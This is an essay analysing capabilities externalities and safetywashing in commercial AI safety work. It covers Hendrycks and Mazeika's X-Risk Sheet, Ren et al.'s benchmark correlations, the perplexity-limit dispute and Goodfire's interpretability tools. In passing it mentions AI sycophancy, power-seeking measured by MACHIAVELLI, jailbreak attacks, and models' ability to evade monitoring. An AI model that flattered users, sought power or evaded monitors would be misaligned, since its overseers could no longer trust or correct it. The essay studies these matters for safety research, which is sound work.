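# Capability externalities and safetywashing as objections to commercial AI safety work

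## What capabilities externalities are and how to test for them

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it happens in universities, charities and the safety teams of large AI developers, but some organisations pay for it by selling products. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, lists five fields where such products might both earn money and make advanced AI safer: evaluation software, monitoring and control of AI agents, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) and computer security. Hobbhahn has a stake in this because he works at Apollo Research, which is building monitoring tools for coding agents. BlueDot's *ai safety needs startups* adds content screening for firms that build applications on other people's models.

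Critics raise two objections to commercial AI safety work. The first is that it makes AI models more capable as well as safer. "General capabilities" are abilities that help with almost any task, such as reasoning, planning and accurate prediction, and an increase in them as a side effect of safety work is called a capabilities externality. The second objection is safetywashing, which means presenting work as a safety advance when it does not improve safety more than it improves other properties of the system. A product can be open to only one of these objections, because safetywashing depends on how the work is described rather than on what it does to capabilities. For example, a company that sold a tool for training stronger models and described it candidly would create an externality without safetywashing. A company would be safetywashing without creating an externality if it licensed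 a stronger model from somebody else and advertised that model's higher safety score as its own safety advance.

Each objection has a research paper behind it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines capabilities externalities and proposes a way to check for them. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for researchers assessing their own papers, and Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks. Neither paper is about safety start-ups, so applying either test to a company requires an inference that its authors did not make.

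### Why a better safety score may not mean a safer model

An existential risk, or x-risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika want research to lower x-risk, but greater intelligence can either lower or raise it. A smarter model avoids blunders more easily, but it can also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of a malicious user. Hendrycks and Mazeika invoke the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, in which someone can be rigorous and well informed without being honest or kind.

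Safety scores are hard to interpret because many of them rise when models become more capable, even without a new safety idea. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate and more robust. Similarly, a model that represents the world more accurately is more useful in general and less likely to cause harm by accident.

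Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate capabilities externalities with three models on a graph of safety against general capabilities. A researcher starts from model A and tries to raise a safety metric. Models B and C both score higher on the metric, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. The safety metric alone would not show this difference. B is safer than A with all else equal. C's extra intelligence, which is the capabilities externality, has mixed effects on safety, so C may be more or less safe than A overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call the externality bad in itself, and they think humanity will eventually need more capable AI.

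The proposed remedy is for researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. The ratio can't be taken literally, because safety and capability metrics have different units, and dividing one by the other gives a number that changes with the choice of scale. The remedy instead requires comparing a model's safety with a default, which is how safe the model would have become from its rise in general capabilities alone. Improvement beyond that default is differential safety progress.

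They also suggest a stricter standard for researchers who want to be more cautious, which is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. They argue that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default. This argument alone supports only the weaker standard, since a method can do that and still make models more capable. The stricter standard also depends on the earlier claim that added intelligence has mixed effects, and on a preference for not gambling on which effect will dominate. How much weight the stricter standard deserves is disputed, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks concern about such side effects is overdone.

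Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers concentrate on reducing the worst risks while capabilities researchers carry on with their work, and that the two groups cooperate as security engineers do with other software engineers. The AI Safety Book chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* describes a related idea, differential technological development, as speeding up safety features while slowing down more dangerous developments. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't ask for the slowing down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly limits its subject to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

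### The two-step test

To test for capabilities externalities, researchers measure how much their method improves a safety metric and how it affects correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or scores in Atari video games. They can then judge whether safety improved by more than capability alone would explain. A cautious researcher can also check that the capability measures hardly changed.

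Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those in a model's training data. A common metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal input. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. They plot this score against ImageNet accuracy for a range of image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so ordinary models lie along a rising trend. A method that only raises accuracy moves a model up along this trend, while a method aimed at anomaly detection can move it above the trend.

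The comparison can be written algebraically, although the paper does not do so. Let *c* be a model's accuracy, *s* its anomaly-detection score, and *f(c)* the score that ordinary models of accuracy *c* reach. Differential safety progress is *s − f(c)*, which is how far the model scores above the trend. The capabilities externality is the change in *c*.

To illustrate how the two can diverge, suppose an ordinary network has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 75%, and that among ordinary networks a ten-point gain in accuracy comes with a five-point gain in AUROC.

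| Change to the network (all numbers invented) | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC of an ordinary network with that accuracy | Differential progress | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 75 | 0 | – |
| New training recipe | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | +10 |
| Better anomaly score, same network | 70 | 80 | 75 | +5 | 0 |
| New recipe and better anomaly score | 80 | 84 | 80 | +4 | +10 |

A paper on the training recipe could truthfully report that anomaly detection rose by five points. But any ordinary network with 80% accuracy would have detected anomalies equally well, so the recipe makes no differential progress. The better anomaly score adds the same five points with no externality. Combining the two gives the highest AUROC in the table. The combination improves the balance, because the network is four points above the trend, but it fails the stricter standard, because accuracy rose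 by ten points.

Real anomaly detection seems to be a favourable case. In a companion post to the paper, Hendrycks and a co-author note that most anomaly detection research takes a fixed model and tries to extract a better anomaly score from it, which largely rules out capabilities externalities. They add that if the existing trend held, even perfect accuracy would come nowhere near solving anomaly detection. This leaves room for research to improve detection beyond what the trend predicts, and a reason to pursue it.

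Other areas are less clear-cut, and the test has limits that matter more for a company than for a paper. It needs a baseline. For image classifiers, researchers can plot dozens of ordinary models and read off *f(c)*, but there may be no such trend for a monitoring service or a red-teaming contract. The result also depends on which capabilities the researcher measures. ImageNet accuracy and Atari scores measure little of what a modern language model can do, and a researcher who didn't test coding or long-range planning would miss a side effect on either.

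Safety work can also speed up AI development without changing any capability score, which makes the effect harder to test for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may themselves be a bottleneck on capability development, because developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research or deployment. If so, a method that made models easier to control would speed up development even if it left their accuracy unchanged.

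### Preferences and truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika think one can predict the capabilities externalities of two popular safety goals before measuring anything. The first goal is training models on users' preferences. Developers of search engines, recommender systems and machine translation have long used human feedback to improve their products. Language-model developers do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using rewards based on people's judgements of its outputs. When those judgements cover tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, training on them rewards competence, because users prefer smarter models, even if the judgements are called "human values".

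The authors would rather have models learn lasting values, such as the goods of friendship and pleasure, or the considerations that moral theories weigh. They acknowledge that their objection depends on which preferences are used in training. It is strong against training on ratings of which summary is better, but much weaker against training on ratings of whether an answer helps someone commit a crime.

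At least one group of researchers working on human feedback has conceded much of the objection. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about how a system should learn from teachers with different areas of expertise. The researchers hope that better learning from feedback will help with tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research. They also write that this line of work has produced large capability gains in language models and plausibly hastens transformative AI. They expect the net effect on existential risk to be good but say they are unsure.

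Hendrycks and Mazeika split the other goal, truthfulness, into accuracy (being right), calibration (matching confidence to how often one is right) and honesty (asserting only what one believes). Accuracy is more or less by definition a general capability, so a project to make models "more truthful" can succeed by making them better informed. They advise working on calibration and honesty instead.

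The split is persuasive, but some difficulties remain. The Brier score, a common measure of how good probability estimates are, mixes accuracy with calibration, so a more knowledgeable model can improve its score without becoming any better at judging its own confidence. The companion post by Hendrycks warns safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main summary for this reason. Honesty research might also advance capabilities. The same post mentions that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which others might then use to draw out more advanced abilities.

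### The X-Risk Sheet

Measurement works for methods that can be scored with a metric. For other work, Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers can fill out and attach to a paper. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities.

Researchers answer questions 9 and 10 in writing. In question 9, they explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The simplest argument is that it has no appreciable capabilities externality. In question 10, headed "Red Teaming", they play devil's advocate and name a way their work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks.

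The other four questions are checkboxes, and a tick is evidence against the work, though not decisive. Researchers tick question 11 if the work advances tasks that ordinary capabilities research already pursues. They tick question 12 if it advances any of a long list of general goals, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. They tick question 13 if general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts how well people do the task, since a model's skill at the task may well track its general intelligence too. Question 14 covers safety gains that arrive along with, or because of, advances in other capabilities or in the study of AI.

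Hendrycks and Mazeika complete the sheet for several existing papers, including a 2018 paper on adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. In adversarial training, an attacker makes small changes to each training input to cause the worst possible error, and the network learns to withstand them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer under question 9 that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires considerably more computation for training, but removes a real security weakness, so it directly improves the balance between safety and capabilities. They admit under question 10 that other research on adversarial training has improved the overall performance of language models. They still leave boxes 11 to 14 empty because they consider this a one-off gain with little more to come, and because it was not part of the 2018 paper.

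They do tick question 8, on competitive pressure, because adversarial training trades off strongly against capability or economic value. They observe that most real-world image classification does not use it. This tradeoff explains both why the method avoids capability externalities and why it is not widely adopted. A company would struggle to survive by selling it unless regulation forced customers to buy it.

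The sheet also relies heavily on the conscience of whoever completes it. In the sheet for a project on moral behaviour in text-based games, the researchers disclose that they modified a widely used software library to run the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, and that this contributes to capabilities research. They leave question 12 blank because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. That may well be right, but they are judging their own work. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) is stricter, stating in answer to question 9 that all capabilities ideas were deliberately removed from the paper. A firm that completed a sheet for its own product would make the same judgements with revenue at stake.

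### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate that some researchers will want to advance capabilities because certain long-term safety problems can only be studied with more capable models. They reply that many important and neglected safety problems can be worked on now, that capabilities research is not neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger models and then use them. This is sound advice for an individual researcher, because staying out of capabilities work will barely delay the models they want to study.

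Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply holds less well where safety needs a particular capability that the rest of the field is not hurrying to build. The reply was not aimed at this version of the objection and does not settle it. A later LessWrong discussion, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, considers this case, with the aim of handing safety research over to AI systems. One commenter there considers compute and access to models more necessary than any such capability, and thinks they have fewer drawbacks.

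Another objection comes from teams that believe their motives are the purest and conclude that they must race to build powerful AI before anyone worse does. The paper questions whether any team could reliably keep a large lead, and argues that even if one could, racing would not necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety. This shifts the burden of proof more than it refutes the objection, since the paper does not estimate either benefit.

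Later work strengthens their side. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that safety researchers use AI systems as tools, and that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation before a stronger one replaces it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If developers behave at all like the participants, a well-meaning team that pulls ahead makes its rivals more likely to develop unsafely. But the game is idealised, and real companies answer to regulators, customers and staff.

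Working at the frontier can also have advantages. *ai safety needs startups* describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a company that started out explicitly for safety and is now clearly accelerating the frontier. It also says Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but leaves open whether the company has done more good than harm. A team that had only published safety papers would probably have received less attention for the same arguments.

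The last objection is that safety work creates false confidence, which leads companies to deploy models too early. Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply to this objection is their weakest. They say that many companies in 2022 plainly had no credible safety effort, and some had no safety team at all, but that the community should guard against a false sense of security in future. This accepts the objection but treats it as a later problem. In their own sheets, they note that a reliable method of detecting hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks could increase military trust in AI and so the risk of weaponisation, although they judge the benefits larger. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, similarly suggests in its answer to question 10 that people may worry less about deceptive AI as a result, and that developers or countries may then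 race harder.

This is probably the most serious of the three objections for organisations that sell safety products, because reassurance is part of what the customer is paying for. A bank may buy a monitoring tool so that it can deploy an agent it would otherwise have held back. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether the tool works as well as the bank believes. The two-step test doesn't help determine this, because both of its measurements are of the model, not the buyer.

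## How to tell whether a safety benchmark measures more than capability

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. For example, a hotel may ask guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also cuts its laundry bill. One forum commenter remembers hearing "safetywashing" among AI ethics researchers in 2018, and AI safety forums took it up in the years before 2024. Forum users mostly applied it to companies that mislead the public into thinking their products are safe or that safety is a high priority for them. A sceptic on one forum pointed out that safetywashing is different from greenwashing because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI developer is going about safety correctly.

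*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., NeurIPS 2024) offers a partial remedy. Ren and colleagues examine whether the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety mostly measure general capabilities. If they do, a developer can raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues do not try to detect deception, and they use the term "safetywashing" to include unintentional cases.

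### From benchmark scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with a table of scores, with a row for each language model and a column for each capability benchmark, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

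They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's row to a single number, its capabilities score. This score is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible, known as the first principal component. When models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the rest, it behaves much like an average across benchmarks. Among chat models, the scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The scores only rank models against others in the same set.

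The last step is to compute each safety benchmark's capabilities correlation, a Spearman correlation that compares the order of the models on capability with their order on safety. Identical orders give 100%, reversed orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give about 0%. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). If four models rank in the same order on both, except that the second and third swap places, then Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 80%. Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between models, so Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply the safety score rises with capability.

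They ran the analysis separately on 27 base models, which have only been through pretraining, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The capabilities score, which drew on 12 benchmarks, accounted for 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among base models and 70.8% among chat models. As a check, they also correlated each safety benchmark with the computation used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

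Ren and colleagues offer two reference points for judging how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models, and anything below 40% counts as low. The 67.5% figure is a little too easy to reach, because a safety benchmark is compared with the combined capability score. That score averages out the quirks of individual tests, so correlations with it tend to be higher than those between two single benchmarks. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with the combined score at about 83% on average, though that figure is somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the score. A fair standard for a high correlation probably lies between 67.5% and 83%.

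The 40% cutoff is also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The uncertainty is probably larger still, because that range assumes the models are independent and eight of them belong to the Qwen-1.5 family.

### What the correlations show

All the results in this table are for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
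|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
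| Brier score on MMLU | Accuracy and calibration together | 95.5% (with accuracy) | – |
| RMS calibration error on MMLU | Calibration alone | 20.1% (with accuracy) | – |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Jailbreak resistance (three kinds of attack) | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
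| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues count GPQA and QuALITY as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capabilities and compute.

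Scores were reversed where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. The more capable chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that would help an attacker.

Ren and colleagues treat negative correlations with capability as low ones and say that benchmarks with such correlations are not prone to safetywashing. Although making a model more capable won't raise its WMDP score, a tiny model that knows no chemistry will look very safe, so a vendor could pass off a weak model as a safe one. A strongly negative correlation therefore calls for the same precaution as a strongly positive one, which is to compare the model with others of equal capability.

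For most areas of safety, Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments for and against a link with capabilities, then show that these arguments would not have predicted the measured correlations. One could argue that adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, is just good generalisation and so a capability, or that it is separate, since clever people still fall for optical illusions. The measured correlation with capabilities depends on the attack. It is 81.5% for ANLI, a set of questions written to fool older models, and −28.4% for an algorithm that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply with harmful requests.

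Two halves of the same benchmark can differ in how strongly they correlate with capability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions are ambiguous, so a model that picks a person is probably relying on a stereotype. Others supply the missing facts and serve as a control. The capabilities correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the control questions, which mainly test reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on the control questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. This is the closest they come to documenting safetywashing by a company.

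"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" sometimes hides variation between tests in its summaries. It describes hallucination benchmarks as generally prone to safetywashing, but on HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up content, the correlation with general capabilities is 89% for dialogue and only 18% for question answering. Anyone assessing work on hallucinations, including that of the interpretability company Goodfire, needs to know which test the work used.

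### How accuracy gets into a calibration score

A small calculation shows how the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. In its simplest form, the score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose model A is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while model B is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are:

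- Model A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
- Model B: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

B's score is much better only because B knows more. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the Brier score into a calibration term, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and a refinement term, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers at a given confidence level. The calibration term is zero for both models, so their scores of 0.24 and 0.09 come entirely from the refinement term.

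The Brier score can rank models in the wrong order on calibration. A model C that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time is overconfident, yet its score of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 beats that of A, which is perfectly calibrated. RMS calibration error, the square root of the calibration term, gives A and B a perfect 0 and C an error of 0.1. Ren and colleagues recommend it for this reason. But its independence from accuracy varies with the data. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation among chat models is 47.9%, above the threshold Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation.

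The Brier score does little harm if researchers use it to compare calibration methods on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to this practice once a metric becomes popular. Early studies of image classifiers' robustness to blur and noise used metrics that controlled for capability, but follow-up work drifted towards metrics that did not. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric.

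### Causes and recommendations

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing. The first is association, where people assume that research from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher must be about safety. The second is public relations, as when a company under public or regulatory pressure reports safety metrics that rise with capability. The third is grant applications, where researchers describe capabilities work as safety work because the funder wants safety research. Only the second is about companies in particular, but a start-up founded by safety researchers with a safety grant is exposed to all three.

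"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report how closely its scores correlate with general capabilities, and that benchmark designers look for safety properties that do not simply rise with capability. It says developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made progress beyond what comes with greater capability. It also recommends rechecking the correlation regularly, since a new training method can change it.

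If a good safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, larger models will probably do better on it anyway, so researchers may achieve more by working on problems that will persist or get worse. Candidates include sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

### From benchmarks to products

A capabilities correlation describes how a benchmark behaves across many models, whereas a safety product usually changes one model or the way a customer uses it. If a tool raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its capabilities, it has made differential safety progress on that measure, even though TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 81.2% across models. A favourable correlation is also no evidence that a product works if its maker switched to a different underlying model without disclosing it. A buyer can use the correlation to judge how suspicious to be of an unexplained score, but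 needs the before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed to learn what the product did.

Correlations across models can also mislead about causes. Developers who can afford large training runs can also afford more safety training, so their models might be both more capable and safer even if capability added nothing to safety. The check against training compute does not rule this out, because compute also reflects the developer's budget. Training can clearly change how a safety benchmark correlates with capabilities. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks has a capabilities correlation of −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, plausibly because developers train many chat models to refuse harmful requests.

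A safety property can still be important when its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. The correlation is based on models' ranks, so it can be high even if none of the models does well enough. The advice to leave such problems to scaling is also more convincing for researchers than for businesses, since a hospital is exposed to the errors of the model it uses now. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

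Age is a bigger problem for the specific figures. The main analysis covers only models with downloadable weights from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Ren and colleagues scored separately, was clearly ahead of all of them. The analysis also predates the spread of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on its own one-number capability index, compared with 6 for other models. Today's correlations could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table, and a company that relies on one should recompute it on current models.

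### The dispute over perplexity

Recomputing the correlations requires a good measure of capability, and in late 2026 the leading developers disagreed about which measure to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the company's case for perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss. Pachocki argues that most modern methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, perplexity might replace a dozen benchmarks.

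Pachocki proposes slowing AI development when necessary by having developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal came at a time of rapid change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

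Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which are described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first drawback is that pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost no capability. The third is that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more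 likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the first objection does not depend on Anthropic's scoring. Epoch AI's index puts o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Measuring capability by pretraining loss would be a serious problem for anyone testing a safety product, because it misses gains from later training. Suppose a company trains a customer's model further by reinforcement learning, and the model improves both at coding and on a safety benchmark. Its pretraining loss has not changed, so by that measure the company has created no capabilities externality, and the entire safety gain looks like differential safety progress.

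Comparing different developers' models by perplexity can also mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any limit on perplexity per token. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

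Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on any text containing one. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick but worry about subtler ones. They still support Pachocki's limit on pre-training perplexity, because an incomplete standard could slow development now and developers could amend it later. A customer comparing two safety products has less reason to accept an incomplete measure, since a benchmark score for the fully trained model is usually easy to get.

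Kaplan would supplement loss with measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first is close to Ren and colleagues' capabilities score. The last could detect safety work that speeds up AI development without changing any capability score.

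## Applying both tests to Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools

Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024 to develop and sell interpretability tools. Its product, Silico, is an AI agent that does interpretability research on a customer's model. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the customer supplies a research goal, and Silico plans the experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results the customer can inspect. Goodfire markets versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

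In its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire says customers can use its platform to shape and monitor their models' behaviour or to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models. For example, it reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by Prima Mente. Goodfire's other partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. The February round raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, after an earlier round of $50 million.

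Goodfire also works with OpenAI, one of the leading developers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the job as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and comments that it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it expected to be more valuable if it did not sell.

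### Intentional design

Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which McGrath wrote in February 2026, sets out the company's main research programme. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to use interpretability during training to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and then choose what it learns.

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that roughly correspond to concepts. Goodfire then compares each feature with the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change the model. If feature *i* has direction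 *dᵢ* and activity *aᵢ(t)* at token *t*, and the gradient there is *g(t)*, the feature's score is the average over the text of *aᵢ(t)* × ⟨*dᵢ*, *g(t)*⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of how far the two directions overlap. A score far from zero suggests that training on the text would affect that feature.

In the example, features for maths and for pirate talk both stand out, along with irrelevant ones such as "transitional phrases beginning with So". A user who complained about the pirate talk could have the training algorithm keep the maths and discard the rest. McGrath also imagines a language model making this choice for every piece of data, guided by a written constitution. He concedes that this is a toy problem with simpler solutions, such as collecting the same answers with and without pirate talk. The example separates the lessons but includes no results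 from a model that learned only the maths.

The essay promises that the same approach will deliver both alignment and sample-efficient learning (learning more from fewer examples). It predicts "a dramatically better return to scale" from the computation developers spend on training. "Capabilities externality" is therefore almost too mild a term for this half of the programme, because more efficient learning is a stated aim.

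### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small Google model. They then used the probes' outputs as rewards for reinforcement learning, which is a different method from the one in the pirate example.

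The researchers gave Gemma questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them by searching the web. The probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. When the probes flag a claim as doubtful, Gemma must maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes score the retraction or correction. Computing these rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000.

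| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with the monitor, corrections inserted into the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model with the monitor, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model with the monitor, corrections inserted, best of 32 drafts | 58% |

The full system reduces hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that come from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which seems to make the model more careful about what it writes next. The remaining 13 points are the net effect of the corrections and retractions themselves. The monitor catches 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandles 42% of those, so the system properly fixes or retracts only about a third of the total.

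### Did capabilities rise?

For the capability side of the two-step test, Prasad and colleagues ran the original and trained models on ten standard benchmarks. The largest fall was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2, and the largest rise was on GPQA, from 26.3 to 27.3. The average change across the ten was −0.02 points. On these figures, the experiment meets even the stricter standard, because hallucinations fell and general capabilities barely changed.

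The capability measurements have gaps, however. They cover the trained model alone, not the full system behind the 58% figure. The researchers' test set-up also drew out much less of the original model's ability than Google's did. The original model scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 72.3 on GSM8K, while Google reports 83.8 and 94.4. The researchers used the same set-up for both models, but a test that elicits so little of a model's ability could miss a change in it. None of the ten benchmarks covers the kind of long tasks that AI agents perform.

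The X-Risk Sheet would raise more concerns than the benchmarks do. Ordinary product teams already work on hallucinations, which is a reason to tick question 11. The work plausibly advances helpfulness and efficiency, which would mean ticking question 12. Question 13 should also be ticked, because education strongly predicts how accurately people write about law or history.

A devil's advocate answering question 10 would point to the method rather than to this particular model. The method makes it cheap to reward any behaviour that is expensive to check, provided the model already represents that behaviour internally. Prasad and colleagues next want to apply it to sycophancy, but also to making code and reasoning shorter without losing performance. Shorter reasoning would make models cheaper to run, which is a capability gain. The most useful missing figure is therefore how much less data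 or computation Goodfire's customers need to reach a given level of general capability. Goodfire could measure this, and it predicts in its essay that the saving will be large.

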